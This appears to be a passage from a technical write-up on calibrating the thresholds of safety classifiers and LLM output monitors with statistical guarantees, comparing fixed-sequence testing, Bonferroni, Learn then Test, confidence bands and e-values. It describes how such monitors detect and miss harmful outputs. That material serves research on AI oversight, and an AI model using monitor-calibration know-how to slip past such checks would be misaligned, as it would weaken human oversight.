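For misses alone, the obvious order is from the lowest threshold to the highest. At the lowest threshold the classifier flags everything and misses nothing, so with 300 unsafe examples the first test is sure to pass. As the threshold rises, the number of misses and the p-value can never fall. At δ = 0.1 the exact test allows nine misses, so the procedure certifies each threshold until it reaches one with ten or more. On a fine enough grid, the highest certified threshold is the tenth-lowest unsafe score, since exactly nine unsafe examples score below it.

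Tong and colleagues reach the same threshold by another route. Their "umbrella algorithm", so called because it works with any classifier that gives a score, sorts the n held-out scores of the class whose error matters most and uses the k-th lowest as the threshold. An error is a score above it. They choose the smallest k for which

v(k) = Σ from j = k to n of C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j) ≤ δ.

Reversing the sign of the scores lets the rule apply to misses, because unsafe inputs with low scores then fall above the threshold. The sum v(k) is the probability that a binomial count with success probability 1 − α is at least k, which equals P(Bin(n, α) ≤ n − k), the exact p-value for n − k misses. With n = 300, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the smallest suitable k is 291, which allows nine misses. The 291st-lowest reversed score is the tenth-highest, so the threshold is again the tenth-lowest unsafe score.

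Fixed-sequence testing needs a grid set beforehand, but the umbrella algorithm can safely take its candidates from the data. The binomial argument that gave the uncorrected choice a 57% chance of failure shows why. The true miss rate is exactly 5% at t\*. The tenth-lowest unsafe score lies above t\* only if at most nine of the 300 unsafe examples score below t\*, which has a probability of 6.5%. For continuous scores, this is the exact chance of failure. Tong and colleagues ran the algorithm, with both the limit and δ at 5%, on the simulation in which the uncorrected choice broke the limit about half the time. At least 95% of the resulting thresholds met the limit.

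Tied scores can cause too many false alarms but no extra misses, because an input that scores exactly at the threshold is flagged. The exact test allows 49 flags among 3,000 safe examples, and a threshold set at the 49th-highest safe score could flag more than 49 if several examples share that score. Setting the threshold just above the 50th-highest safe score prevents this. *VoteAlign* (2026), a detector of adversarial inputs that limits its false alarms with this order-statistic rule, gets the same effect by flagging only scores strictly above the threshold. It also requires a second classifier to confirm each alarm. This step can only cancel alarms, so the false-alarm bound holds whatever the second classifier does, but a bound on misses calibrated before this step would no longer be guaranteed.

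The rule also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. If zero misses among n unsafe examples is not strong enough evidence, no threshold can pass, so (1 − α)^n must be at most δ, and n must be at least log δ / log(1 − α). For a 5% limit and δ = 0.1, this gives 45 unsafe examples. (Tong and colleagues print 29 for this case and 45 for a 10% limit with δ = 0.05, but their formula gives the reverse.) A 2% limit on false alarms with the same δ needs 114 safe examples. These minimums can matter when the important class is rare. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, give the example of a lung cancer data set with 31 cases of the rarer type, where a 5% limit at 95% confidence needs 59. Their alternative has no minimum sample size, but its guarantee depends on the assumption that the features in both classes follow bell curves with the same spread and correlations,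 which would be hard to defend for a safety classifier's inputs.

### Why the same order fails for two limits

The table shows one possible set of counts for the running example at some of the 21 thresholds on a grid from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Misses among 300 | p-value for the miss limit | Flags among 3,000 safe | p-value for the false-alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | under 0.001 | 3,000 | 1 |
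| 0.35 | 4 | under 0.001 | 79 | 0.99 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 0.007 | 55 | 0.28 |
| 0.45 | 7 | 0.016 | 44 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 0.034 | 33 | under 0.001 |
| 0.55 | 11 | 0.18 | 25 | under 0.001 |
| 1.00 | 300 | 1 | 0 | under 0.001 |

Thresholds of 0.45 and 0.50 look good for both misses and false alarms, but a sequence that tests the joint null from either end of the scale never reaches them. At a threshold of 0, the classifier flags every safe input, so the joint p-value is 1, the first test fails, and the search ends with nothing certified. A search from the top also fails at its first test, because the classifier misses every unsafe input there. This happens however good the classifier is and however many examples the operator collects.

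Choosing to start at 0.45 after looking at the table would break the rule that the order must be fixed before the counts are seen. Certifying every threshold whose joint p-value is at most 0.1 is also invalid. For example, suppose that just over 2% of safe traffic consists of near-identical form letters, that these all score exactly t\*, the threshold where the miss rate reaches 5%, and that no other safe input scores as high. Then no threshold meets both limits, because false alarms are slightly too common at t\* or below, and misses are too common above it. With continuous unsafe scores and a fine grid, the highest threshold that passes the miss test lies above t\* in 6.5% of draws, and there it easily passes the false-alarm test. In the other 93.5%, it lies at or below t\*, and in about 8% of those draws it still passes the false-alarm test. The total chance of a wrong certificate is about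 14%, although each test alone has an error rate of at most 10%. The proof that the larger p-value can be used without dividing δ applies to one fixed threshold, and here the threshold depends on the data.

### Three repairs

**(a) Two sequences from opposite ends.** The operator can test the two limits separately. One sequence tests the miss limit from the lowest threshold up, and the other tests the false-alarm limit from the highest threshold down. The operator keeps the thresholds that both sequences certify. Each sequence runs at level δ/2, so its chance of certifying any threshold that violates its limit is at most δ/2, and the chance that either sequence does so is at most δ.

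At level 0.05, the tests allow up to eight misses and 47 false alarms. In the table, the upward sequence certifies every threshold up to 0.50, and the downward sequence certifies every threshold from 1.00 down to 0.45. Both sequences certify 0.45 and 0.50, so the operator may use either threshold.

**(b) One sequence, then one test.** The second repair uses the two classes in turn.

1. On the unsafe examples alone, run the upward sequence at δ/2 and take the highest certified threshold.
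2. On the safe examples, test the false-alarm limit at that one threshold, again at δ/2. Deploy it if the test passes, and otherwise certify nothing.

The first step chooses the threshold using only the unsafe examples, so the second step is an ordinary test of a fixed threshold on fresh data, the safe examples. The procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first step sets it too high or the second step passes a threshold it should have failed. Each of these errors has probability at most δ/2.

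In the running example, the first step moves up the grid and passes 0.40 with six misses, 0.45 with seven and 0.50 with eight. At 0.55 there are 11 misses and the p-value is 0.18, so the sequence stops and 0.50 is the candidate. It flags 33 of the 3,000 safe examples, well under the 47 allowed, so the operator can deploy it. The observed rates are 2.7% for misses and 1.1% for false alarms, and the certified bounds on the true rates are 5% and 2%, with a total failure probability of at most 0.1. If 0.50 had flagged 50 safe examples, it would have failed the second test, and trying 0.45 would have been pointless because a lower threshold flags at least as many.

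That last observation implies that repairs (a) and (b) accept in the same cases if they use the same grid and levels. Let t_M be the highest threshold that passes the miss test and t_F the lowest that passes the false-alarm test. Repair (a) finds an overlap exactly when t_F ≤ t_M. Repair (b) tests false alarms at t_M, and because raising the threshold can never add flags, t_M passes under exactly the same condition. The equivalence would not hold if the levels differed or if one of the rates could both rise and fall as the threshold increased, as precision can.

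As a result, (b) always deploys the highest threshold that (a) certifies. If (b) instead ran the sequence on the safe examples and the single test on the unsafe ones, it would deploy the lowest. The guarantee for (b) also holds when safe and unsafe examples are not independent, for example because annotators wrote a harmless counterpart for each attack. Its own proof doesn't cover this case, since the second step no longer uses fresh data, but (a) needs no independence between the classes, and the threshold that (b) picks is one that (a) certifies.

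When the classes are independent, the operator can set slightly higher levels. If the first step has level δ₁ and the second δ₂, the chance of a wrong certificate is at most δ₁ + (1 − δ₁)δ₂, slightly less than δ₁ + δ₂. The levels can also differ. Unsafe examples are scarcer, so it can make sense to give them a larger share of the budget. Allowing nine misses uses 0.065, and the formula then allows 46 false alarms, for a total of 0.098. The operator must choose this division before seeing the counts.

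**(c) A starting point from other data.** The third repair keeps the joint null and the full level δ but starts testing in the middle of the threshold range. The operator sets aside part of the calibration data, uses it to find a threshold that seems to meet both limits comfortably, and then runs a fixed sequence upwards from there on the remaining data. The order is fixed given the data set aside, so the proof applies. A threshold from an earlier version of the classifier can also serve as the starting point, which leaves the whole calibration set for testing.

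Suppose an earlier version of the classifier ran at 0.45, so the search starts there and moves up. In the table, the joint p-value is 0.018 at 0.45, 0.034 at 0.50 and 0.18 at 0.55, so the search certifies the first two thresholds and stops. An operator who wanted fewer misses could plan a downward sequence instead. If the earlier version had run at 0.40 and the upward search had started there, the first p-value would have been 0.28. The search would have ended without certifying any threshold, even though the next two, 0.45 and 0.50, would have passed. The search should therefore start at the threshold most likely to pass, which may not be the one the operator hopes to deploy.

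Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for the tests. In the running example, setting aside 30% of the data leaves 210 unsafe examples, and the limit on misses was already harder to certify than the limit on false alarms.

Repair (b) is the simplest choice for one threshold and the two class-conditional rates, and it suits an operator who wants as few false alarms as the miss limit allows. Repair (a) is better when the operator wants a certified range, for example to lower the threshold when more reviewers are on duty and raise it when there are fewer. The theorem covers every threshold in the range at once, so the operator can move between them without a new test. Repair (c) suits cases where a credible starting point is already available or the quantity to control has no natural order.

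Precision is one such quantity. MAPIE's *Split Fixed Sequence Testing for Precision Control under Multiple Testing* goes further than (c) by using separate data to learn the order of the candidates as well as the start. It uses the same targets as the earlier precision example, tries 100 candidate thresholds and sets aside 30% of the 500 calibration points to learn the order. It aims to find the certified threshold with the highest recall, which here is the lowest one.

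| Procedure | Certified thresholds | Chosen threshold | Precision on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | not given | 76.9% |
| Bonferroni | 50 | 0.495 | 85.6% |
| Holm | 53 | 0.465 | 85.5% |
| Split fixed sequence | 38 | 0.356 | 81.5% |

Holm's procedure refines Bonferroni by relaxing the significance level after each success. The split sequence certified the fewest thresholds but reached the lowest one, even though it tested on only 350 points. The example's closing text says this method typically certifies the largest set, which contradicts the example's own output. Operators care about the best threshold in the set, and the split sequence did best by that measure, though only on a single random split of synthetic data.

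### Several starts and graphs

An operator who doesn't know where the good thresholds are can start from several places, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the multi-start variant. With m starting points, each sequence runs at level δ/m, so the chance of an error in any of them is at most δ. They suggest a coarse grid of perhaps 20 starts. In the running example, four sequences starting at 0.25, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85 would each run at level 0.025. The sequence from 0.45 would certify that threshold and then fail at 0.50. Starts at 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 would probably certify nothing, because the sequence from 0.40 fails at once and the one from 0.60 begins with too many misses.

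Graph-based testing generalises all of these. Each hypothesis is a node, and the error budget δ is divided among the nodes. When a test rejects a hypothesis at its current level, that node's budget moves along weighted arrows to hypotheses not yet rejected, making their tests more lenient. The fixed sequence is the special case in which the first node starts with all of δ and each node passes its whole budget to the next.

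Unlike a single sequence, a graph can search in both directions from the middle. Suppose the operator puts all of δ = 0.1 on 0.45. If 0.45 passes, half of δ goes to the next threshold up and half to the next one down, and each later threshold that passes sends its share further outwards. In the table, 0.45 passes at 0.1 and 0.50 then passes at 0.05, while 0.55 and 0.40 fail. The certified set is again 0.45 and 0.50, provided that the operator drew the graph before seeing the counts.

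*The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) gives two conditions that are enough to make procedures of this kind valid. First, rejecting more hypotheses must never make the test of a remaining one stricter. Second, the chance of a wrong rejection must be at most δ in the critical case, where the procedure has rejected every false null hypothesis and no true one. In a graph, budgets only move to the remaining hypotheses, which satisfies the first condition. In the critical case, the true nulls share a budget of at most δ, so the chance of rejecting any of them is at most δ.

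### Online monitors calibrated one limit at a time

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply this kind of calibration to monitors that check a language model's output as it is written. After each step, another model estimates the probability that the output so far is safe or correct, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate drops below a threshold. An output therefore triggers an alarm exactly when its lowest estimate is below the threshold. Using the negative of that lowest estimate as the whole output's score makes the monitor an ordinary classifier with a single threshold.

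Schirmer and colleagues calibrate the threshold with conformal risk control and with a second method that gives a stronger, high-probability guarantee. The second method uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus inequality to compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold, then takes the least cautious threshold whose bound is within the limit. The bound is within the limit when the corresponding p-value is at most δ, so if the error rate changes in only one direction as the threshold moves, this is equivalent to testing thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious. The exact binomial test would be slightly less strict.

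The experiments cover factual errors and harmful content. For factual errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct attempted problems from MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics questions. Claude solved 90% and Mistral 26%. OpenAI's o3-mini judged the final answers, and a model trained to check reasoning steps supplied the estimates. For harmful content, the safety classifier Llama Guard scored conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming collection, and a small model trained on the FineHarm data set scored single exchanges from it.

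Over ten runs, the monitor with the high-probability guarantee kept its false-alarm rate within the limit at every level tested, on both kinds of task. A rival method, the e-valuator, learns a separate statistical model for each step and raises an alarm when the accumulated evidence is strong enough. The e-valuator version designed to hold at any stopping time exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's answers, perhaps because it has to estimate the probabilities it relies on. The e-valuators caught more wrong answers in some settings, but they caught them later than the simple threshold, which raised its correct alarms about halfway through a solution. Ten runs are few for judging a failure probability, since a method that broke its limit one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of no violations in ten independent runs.

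The share of failures the monitors caught depended heavily on the score. On FineHarm they caught nearly all the harmful outputs, but with Llama Guard on the red-teaming conversations, the share stayed below 80%. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors using the step checker caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong math solutions. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the checker with the model's own confidence in its words, which requires no extra computation, the share fell to about half.

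A separate experiment on the mathematics problems limited missed detections instead, by calibrating only on incorrect solutions. Both calibration methods kept the missed-detection rate at the chosen level. When that level was low, false alarms were frequent, and they were more frequent for Claude than for Mistral. Schirmer and colleagues link this to Claude's larger share of correct answers, but a false-alarm rate measured only on correct answers does not depend on their share of the total. A likelier explanation is that Claude's errors are harder to spot, or that there are too few of them to calibrate without a wide margin.

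None of the experiments limits both errors at once. Schirmer and colleagues present the choice of which risk to control as an advantage of the method. It is an advantage over the e-valuators, which can limit only false alarms, but limiting missed detections alone puts no limit on the false-alarm rate. Repair (b) would work with these monitors without changing their design. It would use the incorrect or harmful outputs to set the threshold, at half the failure probability, and the correct or harmless outputs, which the missed-detection calibration doesn't use, to run the second test.

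## How much the multiple testing costs

Repairs (a) and (b) both give each limit half of the failure probability, which in the running example lowers the number of misses allowed from nine to eight. Other ways of searching lower it much further. The number can fall because there are two limits, because the operator tries many thresholds, and because some data is set aside to decide where to look, but most procedures lower it for only one or two of these reasons.

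If the threshold is fixed beforehand, both limits can be tested at the full δ. In a search, misses and false alarms need sequences that start from opposite ends of the scale, so each sequence gets δ/2. The Bonferroni correction instead tests the joint null at each of the N candidate thresholds at level δ/N, with no further halving for the second limit. A procedure that uses part of the data to choose its order or starting point tests at the full δ, but on fewer examples.

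The table shows how each choice affects the miss test with a 5% limit and δ = 0.1. The last column gives the chance that a threshold with a true miss rate of 2% passes the test.

| Procedure | Level of each test | Unsafe examples tested | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold, or one fixed sequence | 0.1 | 300 | 9 | 92% |
| Two sequences, one for each limit | 0.05 | 300 | 8 | 85% |
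| Bonferroni, 20 thresholds | 0.005 | 300 | 5 | 44% |
| Bonferroni, 100 thresholds | 0.001 | 300 | 4 | 28% |
| Bonferroni, 1,000 thresholds | 0.0001 | 300 | 2 | 6% |
| Half the data set aside | 0.1 | 150 | 3 | 65% |
| Band valid for all thresholds at once | 0.1 for the whole band | 300 | none | 0% |

All the allowances except the last come from the exact binomial test. With 300 unsafe examples, six misses have a p-value of 0.0066 and five have a p-value of 0.0023, so a level of 0.005 allows five. Four misses have a p-value of 0.0007, so a level of 0.001 allows four. A level of 0.0001 allows only two, because three misses have a p-value of 0.00016. With 150 examples, three misses have a p-value of 0.055 and four have a p-value of 0.126, so the full level of 0.1 allows three.

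Multiple testing tightens the false-alarm test less than the miss test because the false-alarm test uses ten times as many examples. The number of false alarms allowed among 3,000 safe examples falls from 49 to 47 when δ is halved, and to 40, 37 and 33 under Bonferroni with 20, 100 and 1,000 thresholds. At their strictest, the tests allow the classifier to flag 1.1% of safe examples against a 2% limit, but to miss only 0.7% of unsafe ones against a 5% limit.

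### Why the margin grows with the logarithm

The gap between the limit and the highest passing rate is the margin. A standard bound on the lower tail of a binomial count shows how the margin depends on the number of thresholds. If the true miss rate is at its limit α, the chance that the counted rate falls short of it by ε or more is at most

exp( −nε² / 2α ).

Bonferroni requires this chance to be at most δ/N. Setting the two equal and solving for ε gives

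ε = √( 2α log(N/δ) / n ),

with the natural logarithm. N appears only inside the logarithm, and the logarithm only inside a square root, so the margin grows slowly. With δ = 0.1, log(N/δ) is 2.3 for one threshold and 9.2 for 1,000, which is four times as much, so the margin should double. The exact tests give a margin of 2.0 percentage points for one threshold (nine misses in 300, or 3%) and 4.3 points for 1,000, slightly more than double. The bound overstates the margins themselves, at 2.8 and 5.5 points, but predicts their ratio well.

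Testing 20 thresholds instead of one raises the exact margin from 2.0 to 3.3 points, and going from 20 to 1,000 adds only one more point. Coarsening a grid from 1,000 thresholds to 100 therefore reduces the margin by less than a point. Doubling the margin is a problem only because the limit is so close to zero. A margin of 4.3 points is tolerable under a limit of 20%, but it takes up most of a 5% limit.

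Solving the same equation for n shows that the sample size needed for a given margin is proportional to log(N/δ). The next table gives two exact sample sizes for each procedure. The first is the smallest number of unsafe examples with which a threshold that misses none of them can pass. The second is the number, rounded up to the next hundred, at which the test allows a 3% miss rate, as the uncorrected test does with 300 examples.

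| Procedure | Minimum with no misses | Needed to allow 3% misses |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold, or one fixed sequence | 45 | 300 |
| Two sequences, one for each limit | 59 | 400 |
| Half the data set aside | 90 | 600 |
| Bonferroni, 20 thresholds | 104 | 800 |
| Bonferroni, 100 thresholds | 135 | 1,100 |
| Bonferroni, 1,000 thresholds | 180 | 1,500 |
| Band valid for all thresholds at once | 461 | 2,900 |

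Replacing δ with δ/N in the umbrella algorithm's formula gives a minimum n of log(N/δ)/0.0513, where 0.0513 is −log 0.95. For 1,000 thresholds this is 179.6, so the minimum is 180 examples instead of 45.

These differences matter because finding unsafe examples takes so much labeling. At a base rate of one in a thousand, an operator using a Bonferroni search over 1,000 thresholds would have to label about 1.5 million inputs instead of 300,000 to get the same allowance.

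### Why Bonferroni overpays on a single scale

Bonferroni works by adding probabilities. If each of N bad thresholds has a chance of at most δ/N of passing, the chance that at least one passes is at most the sum, which is δ. The sum is close to the true probability only when the bad thresholds pass on different calibration sets. Neighbouring thresholds tend to pass on the same ones, because every unsafe example missed at 0.45 is also missed at 0.50.

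For misses the overlap is complete. Any threshold above the lowest one on the grid that breaks the miss limit has at least as many misses on the calibration set, so it can pass the miss test only if that lowest one passes too. The probability that the miss test wrongly passes any threshold is therefore at most the level of a single test. The same holds for false alarms, starting from the highest threshold that breaks the false-alarm limit. With two limits and N thresholds, the true family-wise error rate under Bonferroni is at most 2δ/N. For 1,000 thresholds and δ = 0.1 that is 0.0002, or one in 5,000, when the operator was willing to accept one in ten. This is also why repair (a) can test every threshold at δ/2, however fine the grid.

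On the grid of 21 thresholds in the earlier table of counts, Bonferroni tests each threshold at 0.1/21, or 0.0048, which allows at most five misses and 40 false alarms. The two thresholds that repair (a) certified had seven and eight misses, so both fail, as does every other threshold on the grid. Holm's procedure doesn't help, because its first rejection also requires a p-value of at most 0.0048, and the smallest joint p-value in the table is 0.018.

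An earlier version of *Learn then Test* tried to measure the overlap and correct only for the multiplicity actually present. It used a bootstrap, which repeatedly perturbs the data to estimate how the test results move together. This was the least conservative method in a simulation, but Angelopoulos and colleagues report that it failed to control the error in their real examples, probably because its guarantee holds only for large samples and theirs were moderate. Fixed sequences exploit the same overlap without estimating it.

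Bonferroni makes more sense when the candidates have no natural order, such as when an operator is choosing among several scores. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared five scores for spotting likely mistakes by an image classifier that may decline to answer. It tested each score with 21 thresholds and three calibration set sizes, and corrected for all 315 combinations at once. With a total failure probability of 0.05, each combination had to pass at a level of about 0.00016.

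At that level, certifying a 5% limit on the error rate among accepted images takes at least 171 accepted images with no mistakes. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scores could not certify the limit at any threshold. One was based on an image's distance from typical examples of its predicted class, and the other combined that distance with two measures of the classifier's confidence. With 1,000 calibration images, the entropy of the classifier's predicted probabilities did best of the scores highlighted in the results. It accepted 84.8% of test images, and the classifier got 2.05% of those wrong. The correction accounts for part of the gap between 2.05% and the 5% limit.

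An operator could avoid some of that correction. Gogulapati corrected for three sizes of calibration set because the study compared them, but an operator has only one. The operator could run five fixed sequences of tests, one for each score, at a level of 0.01 each, and could then certify the limit with 90 accepted images and no mistakes. Each sequence would need a sensible starting threshold, which could come from the 1,000 separate images on which Gogulapati fitted the combined scores. The Bonferroni correction would then be needed only for the choice among five scores, because a fixed sequence can test several thresholds without further correction.

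### Bands that cover every threshold

A different approach puts an upper bound on the error rate at all thresholds simultaneously and accepts any threshold whose bound is within the limit. No grid is needed and no order, and the operator can look at the data as much as they like. For misses, the classical tool is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a distribution counted from a sample can stray from the true one at any point. It applies directly, because M(t) is the distribution function of the unsafe scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate exceeds the counted one by no more than

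√( log(1/δ) / 2n )

at every threshold. For n = 300 and δ = 0.1 this is the square root of 2.303/600, or 6.2 percentage points. A threshold that missed none of the 300 unsafe examples would still have an upper bound of 6.2%, above the 5% limit, so the band certifies nothing. For 3,000 safe examples the margin is 1.96 points, which leaves room for one false alarm. If both bands must hold together, each gets δ/2, and the margin on false alarms becomes the 2.2 points found earlier, which is more than the whole 2% limit.

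The band performs so badly because its margin has the same width everywhere. With 300 examples, the standard error is 2.9 points for a counted rate near 50% but only 1.3 points for one near 5%. The margin has to be wide enough for rates near 50%, where no operator would set a miss limit, so it is wider than necessary for low rates.

In an appendix, Angelopoulos and colleagues review bands that narrow as the rate approaches zero. They quote one in which the gap, divided by the square root of the true rate, is at most √(4 log(8(n + 1)/δ)/n). Such bands are tighter than the constant band when events are rare and samples are large. With 300 examples and a true rate of 5%, though, the quoted band gives a margin of 8.2 points, which is wider than the constant band's. Angelopoulos and colleagues derived sharper versions for general losses, but found that these stayed very conservative until the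 calibration set had about 100,000 points.

They give two reasons to expect a band to do worse than testing. A band has to cover a continuum of settings, while testing covers only a finite list, and a general-purpose band ignores the structure that comes from testing settings in order. The gap is especially large for a single error rate that only rises or only falls with the threshold. The umbrella algorithm also lets the operator take candidate thresholds from the data, and it allows nine misses.

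### What setting data aside costs

Halving the calibration set from 300 examples to 150 reduces the number of misses allowed from nine (3%) to three (2%). A threshold with a true miss rate of 2% then passes 65% of the time instead of 92%, and one with a true miss rate of 3% passes 34% of the time instead of 59%.

A smaller split lowers the chance of passing much less. Setting aside 30% leaves 210 unsafe examples, and the test allows six misses, or 2.9%. A threshold with a true miss rate of 2% then has an 87% chance of passing, slightly better than the 85% that two sequences at δ/2 achieve with the full set. This is partly luck, because the allowance is a whole number and would drop to five with 208 examples. An operator planning a split should therefore work out the allowance for several sizes before choosing one, which is legitimate because the calculation uses no data.

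Whether splitting beats Bonferroni depends on how many candidates the operator would otherwise test. On all 300 examples, Bonferroni allows seven misses with up to six thresholds and six misses with up to 15. A threshold with a true miss rate of 2% then has a 75% or 61% chance of passing, respectively. Giving up half the data reduces that chance more than correcting for six thresholds does, but slightly less than correcting for 15. Someone with three or four plausible thresholds from earlier deployments should therefore keep all the data and use Bonferroni, while someone with hundreds of unordered settings should split. For a single safety threshold, the two sequences of repair (a) are about as good as the best split and don't depend on the set-aside data to identify the right threshold.

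### The comparisons in Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* compares the procedures on real data. One experiment uses MS COCO, a collection of photographs in which a single image can contain several of 80 kinds of object. A neural network scores each possible label, and the system lists those that score above a threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 20% limit on the average share of listed labels that are wrong, with δ = 0.1. They calibrated on 4,000 images and tested on another 1,000, repeating this over 100 random splits.

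All the procedures controlled the error. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe fixed-sequence testing as essentially tight, meaning it used nearly all of the error allowed, and they single out the uniform band for performing poorly. They report distributions of results across the splits but no violation rate for each method. A procedure that is tight at δ = 0.1 should exceed the limit in about one split in ten, and Bonferroni should exceed it in far fewer.

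A second version of the test measures usefulness, with the limit on the share of wrong labels raised to 50%. A longer list is better as long as that share stays within the limit.

| Procedure | Median labels listed per image | 90th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform band | 5 | 12 | 24 |
| Bonferroni | 5 | 13 | 24 |
| Several fixed sequences | 6 | 13 | 25 |
| One fixed sequence | 6 | 13 | 26 |

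The differences are small, a single label for the typical image, as the margin formula predicts for a large sample and a generous limit. With 4,000 examples and a limit of 20%, the margin is 1.5 points for one threshold and 3.0 points for 1,000, so testing 1,000 thresholds uses up only 15% of the limit. In the running example, it uses up 87% of its limit. The choice of procedure therefore matters much more for a safety classifier with a few hundred unsafe examples than the COCO results suggest.

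The second experiment uses ImageNet, a set of photographs each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. The classifier labels an image only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and at most 15% of the labels it gives may be wrong. The calibration set has 5,000 images in the latest version of the paper and 30,000 in an earlier one. In the earlier version, Angelopoulos and colleagues again found all the tests valid, the best of them essentially tight and the uniform band very conservative. With a conservative threshold, the classifier declines to label many images that it would have labelled correctly.

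One experiment in the earlier version does report a violation rate for two limits. A system had to recognise images unlike its training data and list plausible labels for the rest, with limits of 5% and 1% on the two error rates. With 8,000 calibration images, the settings chosen by a graph-based test broke a limit in 10% of 1,000 random splits, which equals the δ that Angelopoulos and colleagues had set. So testing two limits together can be less conservative than the joint test on a single threshold was, at least when each error has its own setting to adjust.

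Their simulation is harsher, because the good settings lie at an unknown place in the middle of the range. It has 1,000 candidate settings, 5,000 examples and a true error that falls and then rises. With an error limit of 20%, choosing the largest setting whose counted error was within the limit reached 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with no guarantee. Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing both reached 0.56, and the uniform band certified no settings. Testing in a fixed order helps only if the order leads towards the good settings, and at this limit it did no better than Bonferroni.

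### A rival that beat Learn then Test

*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids multiple testing. Its method is for systems that apply several scores to an output in order of priority. Each score has its own threshold and response, such as a refusal or a warning, and the first score to exceed its threshold determines the system's response. Each response has a loss, and each score has a limit on the average loss from the responses it triggers.

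The method sets the thresholds one at a time. Raising the first threshold makes the first response less frequent, so the method picks the lowest threshold that keeps that response's average loss within its limit. To be safe, it includes one imaginary example with the worst possible loss in the average, as conformal risk control does. It then sets the second threshold in the same way for the outputs that get past the first, and so on. Because a higher first threshold lets more outputs reach the second score, the method calculates each later threshold as if the earlier ones were slightly higher than they are.

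Joshi and colleagues tested their method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set of questions, many of them likely to draw harmful answers. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers. Llama Guard supplied two scores, one averaging its probabilities for violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and the other for non-violent crime, defamation and breaches of privacy. The third score measured the answering model's uncertainty about its own words. The system refused to answer if any score exceeded its threshold. They calibrated on 500 examples, tested on another 500 and averaged the results over ten random splits. The method kept each of the three costs close to its budget, and the answers it let through were less unhelpful on average than those let through by three versions of Learn then Test.

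This result is weak evidence of how well Learn then Test can do at its best. The baseline used the Bonferroni correction, even though the losses in this problem move in a known direction with each threshold, which suggests an order for the tests. Testing values of the first threshold in sequence, then values of the second, would have avoided most of the correction. The baseline also used approximate p-values from the central limit theorem, which removed its exact guarantee. They did not necessarily worsen its performance, because such approximations can certify thresholds too easily when samples are small.

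A larger handicap came from the attempt to make the comparison fair. MultiRisk controls the average cost over calibration sets, while Learn then Test limits the chance that any one calibration set leads to a broken limit. To put them on the same footing, Joshi and colleagues gave Learn then Test a smaller budget,

(β − δV) / (1 − δ),

where β is MultiRisk's budget and V is the largest cost in the calibration set. The formula assumes that whenever the guarantee fails, the cost jumps to its maximum. Real failures are usually slight, with a cost just over budget. In each comparison, Joshi and colleagues varied one budget and held the other two at a tenth of V. For those two, the formula gives Learn then Test 5.3% of V at δ = 0.05, about half of what MultiRisk could spend. At δ = 0.1 it gives nothing.

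The experiment also measures something different from a safety classifier's two error rates. Its budgets limit refusals, although Joshi and colleagues describe these limits on the Llama Guard scores as safety constraints. The budgets resemble limits on false alarms, but they also count justified refusals, and none of them limits the harmful answers that get through. The method also could not set a single threshold with limits on both misses and false alarms, because it needs a separate threshold for each budget.

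The small imaginary loss is worth including when samples are small. Joshi and colleagues compared MultiRisk with a plain version that omits the safety adjustments. With 500 examples, the two behaved alike. In a constructed case with 20 examples and rare but very large losses, the plain version had an average loss of 0.67 against a limit of 0.23, while MultiRisk averaged zero. Where a guarantee on the average is enough, this correction provides it without a multiple-testing penalty. If the stronger guarantee is needed, the two fixed sequences provide it for a single threshold, with one fewer miss allowed.

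### E-values

E-values are an alternative to p-values that let the operator make more decisions after seeing the data. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null. By Markov's inequality, the chance that an e-value reaches 1/δ under the null is at most δ, so with δ = 0.1 a threshold passes if its e-value is at least 10.

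For the miss limit, an e-value can be built like a series of bets that the classifier is better than its limit. Choose a hoped-for miss rate q below α₁, and after K misses among n unsafe examples calculate

E = (q/α₁)^K × ((1 − q)/(1 − α₁))^(n − K).

With q = 2% and a limit of 5%, each unsafe example the classifier catches multiplies E by 1.03, and each miss multiplies it by 0.4. If the true miss rate is 5% or more, the average multiplier is at most 1, so E is a valid e-value. With 300 unsafe examples, E is 14.8 after seven misses and 5.7 after eight, so the test allows seven. No other choice of q would allow eight, but the exact binomial test allows nine. If the true miss rate is 2%, the classifier has a 75% chance of passing the e-value test, compared with 92% for the exact test.

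In exchange, the operator can check E after every new label and stop as soon as it reaches 10. Checking the binomial p-value that often would give a bad threshold many chances to pass by luck. If the true miss rate is 2%, E reaches 10 after about 190 unsafe examples on average, compared with the 300 that the fixed plan always uses. Farzaneh and Simeone also present e-values that accumulate over time as a way to reduce the number of labels. But at a true miss rate of 3%, the same bet would need about 870 examples on average, because E grows slowly when the miss rate is that close to the limit.

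*Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) extends this to many hypotheses. The procedure assigns an e-value to every possible group of hypotheses, such as the average of the e-values in the group. It certifies a threshold only if every group containing that threshold's hypothesis has an e-value of at least 1/δ. The hypotheses for the thresholds that truly break a limit form one of these groups, so certifying any of those thresholds requires that group's e-value to reach 1/δ, which happens with probability at most δ.

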